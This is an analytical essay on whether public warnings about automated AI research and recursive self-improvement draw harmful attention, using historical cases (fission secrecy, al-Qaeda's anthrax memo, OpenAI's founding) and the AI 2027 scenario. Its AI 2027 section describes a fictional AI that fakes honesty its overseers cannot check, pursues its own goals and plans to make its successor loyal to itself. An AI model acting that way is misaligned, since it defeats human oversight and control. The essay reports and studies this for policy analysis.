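# Developers' Public Targets for Automated AI Researchers and the Value of Outside Warnings

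## What an attention hazard is and why warnings are called redundant

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research, from designing experiments to running them and judging the results. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, already hand some of this work to their models. OpenAI hopes to go much further and have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

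Some people who fear where automated AI research leads have also been afraid to talk about it, because a listener who learns that AI may soon build better AI, and that the first to get there could gain a huge lead, might start their own project. That fear made sense while the idea circulated mainly among futurists. It is less obvious what harm an outsider can do by warning of a goal when the company pursuing it has publicly named the month it aims to get there. Warnings may still do some harm, since even a public idea can gain followers each time someone repeats it.

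### Machines that design machines

The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The passage on the explosion includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A reader could easily remember what Good thought the machine promised but forget this condition.

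The process can repeat, a step that Good left implicit and Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at AI research along with everything else. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term for quite different things. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses it very broadly, to cover cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which by OpenAI's own measurements is already happening. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses a separate term, "intelligence recursion", for fully autonomous AI research.

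This looseness causes confusion. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the members soon found they had to settle what they meant by the term. If RSI includes cases where humans still do some of the steps, he notes, it seems to be happening today. OpenAI asks readers not to take its reports on research acceleration as a sign that it intends to pursue "full RSI". A company can therefore set a date for an automated researcher without endorsing the stronger thing that many outside warnings are about, which is AI systems that design and build their own more capable successors.

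Such a loop may or may not explode. In the common mathematical model, an AI system's capability grows at a rate proportional to its current capability raised to some power. If the power is one, growth is exponential. If it is below one, growth is slower, and if it is above one, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes that last result literally, since something would stop the real process first. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, which would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. Much less extreme growth would still be a concern. By the arithmetic in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

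Ord gives several reasons why RSI might still be very dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. A single system with bad aims could corrupt all of its successors. RSI would also widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely. This last point complicates issuing a warning, because a company or a defence ministry can read it as a reason to hurry.

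### How true information does harm

The vocabulary for this problem comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the hazard is a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in a summary of Bostrom's typology. So the lack of any known case in which a warning started a race would not by itself show that the hazard was imaginary.

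Bostrom sorts hazards partly by what kind of information passes from one person to another:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people already "know". If defenders concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives.

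In the viral example, attention does harm by shortening an attacker's search. The attacker has many possible methods and doesn't know which would work best, but can narrow the options by learning which ones worry defenders.

A warning about RSI rarely contains data that would help anyone build such a system, and the idea has been in print since 1965. But a warning can still draw attention to the idea. Bostrom argues that discussing a public idea can do further harm, since each discussion can make the idea more salient. He also cautions that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

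Bostrom classifies the harms but does not assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His leading example, the viral case, also fits AI imperfectly because the adversary in it wants to hurt people and is choosing a method. A company racing to automate AI research wants the profits, the science or the lead over its rivals, and may believe that the result will be good. Attention would instead have to influence such a company by changing what it thinks it stands to gain.

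### How a warning misfires

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes that route in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). He imagines someone trying to get a friend to care about the risks of AI by arguing that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes and that building it too hastily could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, so the speaker starts with that claim. It is also the easier one to understand. The friend accepts it, never quite absorbs the case against haste, and sets out to make sure that the right people or the right country build powerful AI first.

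Karnofsky thinks the friend has picked up a "competition" frame, focused on who will build powerful AI, when the speaker meant to convey a "caution" frame, focused on whether everyone might lose. He sees some merit in both frames but expects people to overrate competition. He thinks merely calling AI dangerous doesn't solve the problem, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". He worries most about people in and around government, especially in national security, where he sees a strong habit of trying to stay ahead of other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly warns that officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

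A small game from Conitzer makes the mechanism more exact. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings the starter a benefit of 1, and every project that starts does expected damage *r* to both players. One player's payoffs then look like this:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold off | −*r* | 0 |

Starting improves a player's result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so each player starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*; if both hold off, each gets zero. When *r* is between one half and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by starting but both end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer's example uses *r* = 3/4. At *r* = 1/4, both start and both gain. At *r* = 3/2, neither would want to start even if the other held off.

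*r* measures damage relative to benefit, and the same warning can lower or raise it, depending on which part the listener takes in. It fell for Karnofsky's friend, who raised his estimate of the benefit and left his estimate of the damage unchanged. A listener who took in the whole argument might raise *r* instead, perhaps past the point where starting makes sense for anyone.

Conitzer also considers a case where the damage from each player doesn't accumulate, because RSI either ends in disaster or doesn't, however many players start it. With *r* at 3/2, a player then does best to match its rival, holding off if the rival does and starting if the rival starts, since the risk is there anyway. He thinks this is closer to an argument people give for going ahead. A player's choice in this version depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the rival's own announcement seems likely to shape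 that expectation more than an outsider's warning does. This toy model has two identical players and a made-up number for the risk, so it can't show which version the world resembles.

Karnofsky says he has seen warnings misfire in something like this way in several significant instances, but he declines to give examples, so readers have only his word for it. He doesn't conclude that people should keep quiet, and he disagrees with the argument that efforts to raise awareness have done net harm by drawing investment into AI. He thinks that without those efforts, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost no awareness of the risks and almost nobody working on them, which seems worse to him on balance.

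He recommends care about what is said. The message he most wants to accompany any talk of powerful AI is that it could harm the very people who build it, because this directly undercuts the case for getting there first. In his own earlier essays, he raised the danger of AI with bad aims before he discussed how soon powerful AI might arrive. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He chose the phrase "most important century" partly because a hundred-year span would be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. OpenAI's target, by contrast, is a specific month, March 2028.

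### The redundancy claim and its rival

This contrast is what makes outside warnings look redundant. An outside warning is a public warning about AI self-acceleration from someone who doesn't speak for a frontier developer. The redundancy claim holds that such warnings now add little harmful attention, and it rests on three premises:

1. The actors who could race to automate AI research already know about the possibility.
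2. They already attend to it, in the sense that it shapes their plans and spending.
3. A further warning from outside barely changes what they do.

Some evidence for the first premise is easy to find. Besides the large developers, Conitzer lists several start-ups in the field, including Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) already saw the automation of their field as a serious risk, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement.

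However, Bostrom's point about attention is that people can know of an idea and still not act on it, so the claim that warnings are redundant also needs the premise about plans and spending. A company's dated target seems to be good evidence for that premise, at least for that company. It is much weaker evidence about a government or an investor that has heard of RSI and not yet decided what to do about it.

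The premise about changed behaviour is the hardest to check. Even an actor that already plans to automate AI research might speed up if a warning persuades it that the prize is larger, or a rival closer, than it thought. The redundancy claim holds only if these effects are small compared with those the developers' own announcements have already had. One point in its favour is that Karnofsky's speaker had to present the exciting half of the argument before the frightening half. Once companies advertise the exciting half themselves, a warner can spend more time explaining why haste is dangerous.

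The rival claim is that outsiders' warnings still add credibility, urgency or remedies that the companies' own warnings do not. Conitzer observes that people often dismiss company warnings as product hype, particularly when some of the companies may soon go public at very high valuations, though he wonders what sort of company would advertise how much damage its product can do. Someone with no product to sell may be easier to believe.

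A target date reveals what a company hopes for but may not reveal how close it is, so outsiders may not know how urgent the situation is. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, leaving outsiders unaware of it and cut out of high-stakes decisions. Outsiders couldn't report an explosion they didn't know about, but they can press for disclosure beforehand.

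OpenAI wants AI labs to be required to track and publicly report indicators of RSI. Ord lists restrictions that would constrain a developer more, such as monthly limits on capability gains, enforced pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some approaches to RSI. Since the companies propose some remedies themselves, the case for outside warnings must be that outsiders will propose or support measures that a developer would be slow to request.

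A person can hold both claims, since one is about the harm warnings do and the other about the good, but they are in tension. If another warning changes little because everyone has heard it before, it presumably does little good either. Anyone who holds both claims has to explain why the same words would move legislators or voters but not potential racers. This is especially hard to explain for governments, where officials who might respond to a warning by joining the race work alongside those who could impose a remedy.

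## Earlier warnings that drew attention to their subject

Karnofsky gave no examples of the misfired warnings he had seen, so anyone testing the worry has to look for better-documented cases. The best-documented began in 1939, when nuclear physicists argued over whether to publish what they were learning about uranium. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed the argument from their letters, cables and later interviews.

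### Szilard asks for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he was considering then, and suspected that he wanted money from his patent.

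In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that physicists in Europe had discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

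On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group he believed was working on fission. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he told Joliot there should be no publication if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, as Weart summarises it, was much more tentative. Szilard mentioned the danger of bombs, suggested that physicists might need to hold back their results, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

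Szilard and his friends organised a serious effort only after that. The Columbia group had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep such a secret. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

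Joliot refused. His group cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was partly a misunderstanding. The Washington physicists had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction, but the news service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of theirs. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth also attributes the refusal to something already in print, apparently a single letter. Weart found further reasons: Joliot believed in open science, his group needed to publish first to attract money for industrial nuclear power, and the French doubted that everyone would honour a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found the scheme more plausible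 if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

On 22 April the French published a note estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French note set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

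The causal evidence is good for Britain and Germany, where several people independently approached their governments in response to the same publication. It is less clear how much delay silence would have caused. The Columbia physicists already had a similar result, and German physicists could have made the measurement themselves, though Weart notes that few laboratories were equipped for it.

Few of the people involved were learning of the bomb for the first time. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, describes it as "common knowledge" in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer, though few people analysed what this would mean. This is a problem for a simple version of the redundancy claim, because an idea can be in the newspapers before any ministry has funded work on it, and one more publication can then make a large difference. However, the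 publication that made the difference reported a measurement by a leading laboratory. Szilard had been giving warnings for years and had influenced hardly anyone.

The case also shows how one group that publishes can make everyone else's silence useless. As soon as Fermi saw the first French paper, he concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, since they would know his results and he wouldn't know theirs. The administrator who had to decide thought secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. Today, a developer that announces a goal of automating AI research is in Joliot's position, because outsiders can't make the goal secret again by keeping quiet.

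After failing to keep physicists quiet, Szilard turned to the American government. He wrote the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the letter encouraged the United States to begin building an atomic bomb. Smyth credits much the same small group of foreign-born physicists with the early efforts to secure both secrecy and government support. Their strong fear of the Nazis motivated both efforts.

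This looks like Karnofsky's "competition" frame, except that the people giving the warning had adopted it themselves. At first the letter led only to a government committee that did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral observing one of its rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they felt the need. The letter is an example of a warning that became a request to build, but it's poor evidence that a warning alone can start a race.

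### What the silence protected and what it revealed

The scientists eventually censored themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors in February 1940. That spring Fermi agreed, under protest, to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon would work as a reactor material. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and switched to a rare alternative that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. After two Berkeley physicists published a revealing paper in June, a committee of scientists under Gregory Breit took control of all American fission papers within a few weeks.

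Everyone knew about the idea of a bomb, but silence therefore still worked for a while because it concealed a specific number that rivals needed. Bostrom calls this kind of information a data hazard, and a general warning doesn't contain any.

But the silence also drew attention to the research. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and build one. Flyorov had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, so he was well placed to notice the gap. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's director, later said that the complete lack of American response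 to that discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his remark third-hand, from a book by Herbert York.

This story is easy to overstate, because Soviet scientists didn't need the silence to think of a bomb, and Stalin also had spies. In February 1941, Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the commissar to organise military work on atomic energy, basing the case on recent research papers, most of them from abroad. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 to prodding from his own scientists and to intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project. According to Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, Stalin rebuked his leading academics for negligence after Flyorov's complaint, but agreed to a small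 project only in December 1942, after further scientific and intelligence work. In September 1944, the programme's director was still pleading for more support.

Flyorov's inference was correct and reached the top of the Soviet state, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the spies. The episode is better evidence that silence can attract attention than that this silence caused the Soviet bomb. Flyorov learned something because the researchers themselves had stopped publishing. If newspaper columnists had stopped writing about atomic bombs, he would have had much less reason to suspect anything. For AI, the episode is a reason to watch for developers going quiet, but it has little bearing on whether an outsider's silence would reveal anything.

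### Al-Zawahiri's memo

Al-Qaeda is a much closer match to Bostrom's adversary, who learns which weapon to pursue from what defenders fear. Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul in 2001 for $1,100. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising his account, reports that someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand documents.

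The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message about biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of them" because its enemy kept saying in public how worried it was that such weapons were easy to make. Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know* prints the same passage, but both texts come from the same computer, so Bergen's doesn't independently corroborate the other.

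This testimony is unusually direct, and few people who act on a warning in this way leave a written explanation. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague about his own reasons at the time, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the influence of Western officials. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, he and Atef started a programme the following month.

Even so, his claim that al-Qaeda "only became aware" of the weapons through the enemy can't be entirely right. The structure the organisation formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition among the group's leaders, who saw acquiring the weapons as an obligation years before the September 2001 attacks. According to a different article from the Combating Terrorism Center,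 al-Qaeda stepped up its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, which would put the programme's origins well before the memo.

Accounts also differ on what drew al-Qaeda's attention. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. That attack became famous without anyone having to warn about it. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may instead have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who in November 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. Searchers allegedly found a photograph of the broadcast in Afghanistan. This suggests a link, but al-Zawahiri didn't name Cohen in the quoted passage.

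Most plausibly, al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people, and public alarm made one method look more promising. The alarm also made the method look easier than it was. The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, al-Zawahiri dismissed its first scientist in 2000 after poor results, and the American-led invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory in 2001. Public attention led the group to pursue the method but didn't give it the means to succeed. Its failure is no reassurance about a listener with billions of dollars and a staff of experts, though such a listener is also less likely to need a warning to get the idea.

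### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a comparable claim about AI, writing on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky was by then among the best-known people warning that it could kill everyone. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) records that Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

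Yudkowsky's response is less clear. The newsletter quotes no direct reply to Altman and says only that he seemed to want nothing to do with acceleration. Later that month it discussed a podcast on which he had warned that reckless AI development would soon kill everyone, so he had evidently not decided to stop warning. Some people online have since claimed that he admitted to helping bring about both companies, but they repeat this as a half-remembered remark, which is too unreliable to use as evidence.

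*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for The New York Times. It reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, attended a party in 2010 at the San Francisco house of the investor Peter Thiel, who later backed the company. Thiel had also funded Yudkowsky, whom he now attacks as an enemy of science, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. His support for both Yudkowsky and DeepMind makes Altman's claim about the company's funding plausible, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's warnings persuaded him to invest.

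Elon Musk's case comes closer to showing that a warning can draw attention to its subject. When he told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there and destroyed them. Musk hadn't considered that danger. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Musk resembles Karnofsky's friend with a large bank account, although Hassabis was building a company rather than trying to stop one.

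Musk later quarrelled over AI with Larry Page, who ran Google. An excerpt from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, published by Big Think, reports that the two stopped speaking, and that a few weeks later Musk met Altman and others at the hotel where they conceived OpenAI. Its founders were soon comparing themselves with a rival, whatever part fear of AI had played in its founding. After a DeepMind system beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, Musk complained to Altman that they had fallen hopelessly behind Google.

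Altman's remark carries some weight on the decision to start OpenAI, which he witnessed first-hand. On DeepMind's funding, he is repeating what he had learned about another company. He also had reasons to make the remark, since crediting a prominent critic with speeding up AI makes the criticism look self-defeating and takes some of the responsibility off the companies that built the systems. Altman himself marked the phrase "more than anyone else" as opinion, and no record could settle it.

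It is harder to work out what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, told TIME that he doesn't know what life will look like "if we survive" superintelligent AI, so at least one founder takes the danger seriously and builds anyway. Someone like that might have pursued AGI whatever others wrote about it, but perhaps later or with less money. The record supports the view that arguments about AI risk helped a few ambitious people find one another, as well as investors who had then heard little else on the subject. It isn't enough to estimate how many months or years sooner AGI will arrive as a result.

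## AI 2027, an outside warning published before the targets

Altman was describing the influence of warnings from years earlier, which people now have to reconstruct from memory. A more recent warning, *AI 2027*, is better documented. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025, about six months before OpenAI set public dates for automating its research. It tells a month-by-month story in which an American company automates AI research and, by the end of 2027, reaches superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The warning came from outside OpenAI, but its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance there before leaving and knew the company from the inside.

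### From coding assistants to a year of progress in a week

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that speeds up AI research in order to beat its American competitors and a Chinese rival. AI 2027 tracks the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, meaning methods that get more out of the same computing power. It includes the time experiments take to run, so it rises much more slowly than the speed at which AI writes code.

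| Date in the scenario | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | Later versions of Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top human experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outdoes the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI dominates AI research, and the White House notices | 25 |
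| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

The important step in AI 2027's scenario is from automating coding to automating research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power and someone still has to judge which ones are worth running, a skill AI 2027 calls "research taste". With coding automated, OpenBrain can quickly build training exercises for research taste too. It gives teams of Agent-3 copies a few hundred chips and a research problem, and scores them on how impressive their results are. By June most of the company's human researchers can't usefully contribute, although research would still slow by half without them.

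AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress. OpenBrain's computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5. A high multiplier also brings the company sooner to whatever limits human researchers would eventually have reached. If those limits were five to ten years away at the human pace, the company would reach them in 18 to 37 days with a multiplier of 100.

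Critics have attacked the largest multipliers. In a post summarised in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, Steve Newman called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process you can't accelerate limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of AI research stayed at its old pace, the whole could never go more than ten times faster. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that an AI better than humans at every research task would leave no hard-to-automate tasks to slow research down. Greenblatt accepted that computing power would still be a bottleneck, but guessed that the best employees of AI companies already use it about ten times better than the median one, and that AI could extend the gap much further. His answer to the argument about tasks seems fair, but on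 computing power he is extrapolating well past the human range, where nobody has data.

Things go wrong in the scenario because OpenBrain can't check its systems' goals. It trains them to succeed at tasks, but can distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty only on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success and progress in AI, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Safety researchers find suggestive evidence, someone leaks their memo to The New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the Chinese company is two months behind. The scenario has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes the possible outcome as human extinction by 2030.

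### What the companies had left out

OpenBrain's goal was already familiar in April 2025. AI 2027 notes in its preface that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and that Altman had said OpenAI was setting its sights on superintelligence and a "glorious future". It adds in a footnote that safety researchers had for years discussed automated AI research as the most important dangerous capability. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo said it was an "open secret" that many people at the companies expected something like his scenario. He thought they were too busy making it happen to write about it.

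*AI 2027* added a worked-out mechanism, a sequence of events, dates and a bad ending. Kokotajlo complained in the same interview that the companies' own visions lacked some of these. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave no dates and assumed that someone would solve the problem of giving AI the right aims. A blog post that Altman published on the day of the interview went year by year, but Kokotajlo was disappointed that it explained so little about how to make AI safe or who would control it.

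Little of the added material was useful to developers as technical instructions. One of Agent-3's breakthroughs, a way for AI to reason without writing its thoughts down as text, comes from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta. Another generalises the method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The multipliers are more worrying as an attention hazard, because they quantify how much a developer could gain. The story also contains much of what Karnofsky calls the competition frame. Its White House believes it must keep building or "catastrophically lose to China", and its defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent defenceless. A national security official could finish *AI 2027* more worried about losing the race to China than about Agent-4.

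In the story, though, nobody joins the race after reading a warning. China's leader commits to AI because hawks in his party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, and China keeps up by stealing Agent-2. The American government reacts mainly to what OpenBrain's systems can do. The one warning with large effects is the leaked memo, which makes many legislators want to stop AI and leads foreign governments to demand a pause. This is fiction, so it is evidence only of what the authors expected warnings to do. Max Harms doubted even the Chinese part. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, he praised the emphasis on recursive self-improvement. But according to the authors' summary of his criticisms, he didn't think China would need to "wake up". If he is right, the Chinese government had less to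 learn from a warning than the plot implies.

### The objection that the forecast could fulfil itself

Saffron Huang, a researcher on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, objected soon after AI 2027 came out that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She expanded on this in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. AI 2027 had advertised its authors' forecasting credentials and then told one smooth story, and she thought this would give most readers the illusion that its near-term events were basically inevitable. People who feel that the future just happens to them are less likely to try to change it. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing. She wanted AI 2027 to point out where somebody could have chosen differently. She also compared forecasts to venture capital, where enough hype about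 a product can bring in the money that makes it win.

One document could do two kinds of harm, by leading some readers to give up opposing a race and by making investors more eager to fund a competitor in it. Huang concentrated on the first harm. Sun raised the second with Kokotajlo, asking whether technologists might build what they read about. She also asked whether AI systems trained on the scenario might learn to behave like the AIs in it.

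He dismissed the worry about training data, saying that an AI which would take over because it had read a story was never safe to build. But he took seriously the worry that companies might use the scenario in their pitches to investors, or cite it to justify cutting corners on safety because China or a careless competitor would otherwise win. He argued that these companies would be rationalising what they already wanted to do, and would find another excuse without his scenario. He also thought the benefits far outweighed the risk, because people who understood where AI was heading could steer away from the dangers. He compared silence to refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver accelerated. Even so, he said, the concern "does keep me up at night a bit".

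Kokotajlo's first defence is the redundancy claim, which he made months before OpenAI announced the dates that are now the best evidence for it. The claim is fairly convincing about the companies but less so about their investors, who may not have made up their minds. An investor expects a company to exaggerate what its product will do, and might take the same prediction more seriously from a critic who left the company over safety. The critic's independence makes the warning more credible, which would also make it useful in a sales pitch. Kokotajlo offered no example of a company using it that way, so the size of this effect is a guess.

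*AI 2027* also tried to answer the objection in advance. A footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, denies presenting a recommendation as a prediction in order to make it come true, and says the writers hope the events don't happen. This settles what they intended, but Huang's complaint wasn't quite about intent. SE Gyges, a critic, objected for a different reason. Someone who leaves OpenAI over safety seriously disagrees with it but may keep most of its assumptions. If so, the scenario is weaker as independent confirmation that OpenAI's plans are feasible.

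Huang told Reboot that Kokotajlo had told her directly that he didn't expect to influence the companies much, and that he thought policy recommendations would make more sense to people who already understood the default path. She thought he probably underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the scenario and the recommendations together. That seems reasonable, because although waiting would have delayed the scenario by some months, readers alarmed by it would have had policies to ask for.

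### Six months between the scenario and the targets

The scenario reached people at OpenAI. According to AI Futures Project, within weeks almost a million people had visited the website and members of the team had given a talk at the company. OpenAI announced its dates that October, but the order of events doesn't show that the scenario caused the targets.

OpenAI probably had the idea already. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that while working there he wrote an earlier, private scenario in which one company takes the lead and starts an intelligence explosion. In 2023, OpenAI also published a plan to use AI for research on keeping AI safe, which AI 2027 borrowed for OpenBrain. Both the forecasters and the company could see AI systems completing longer and longer coding tasks, and either could have extended that trend to automated research without the other's help. AI 2027 might still have affected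 the timing or the decision to announce a date, but establishing that would require something like an account from the people who chose the dates.

### Grading the forecast

Kokotajlo had earned some trust before 2025. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that anticipated $100 million training runs, sweeping AI chip export controls, and having AI reason step by step. Alexander presented the new scenario as the promised sequel to that forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo was pushing his dates back, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* still attributed his influence partly to the 2021 post.

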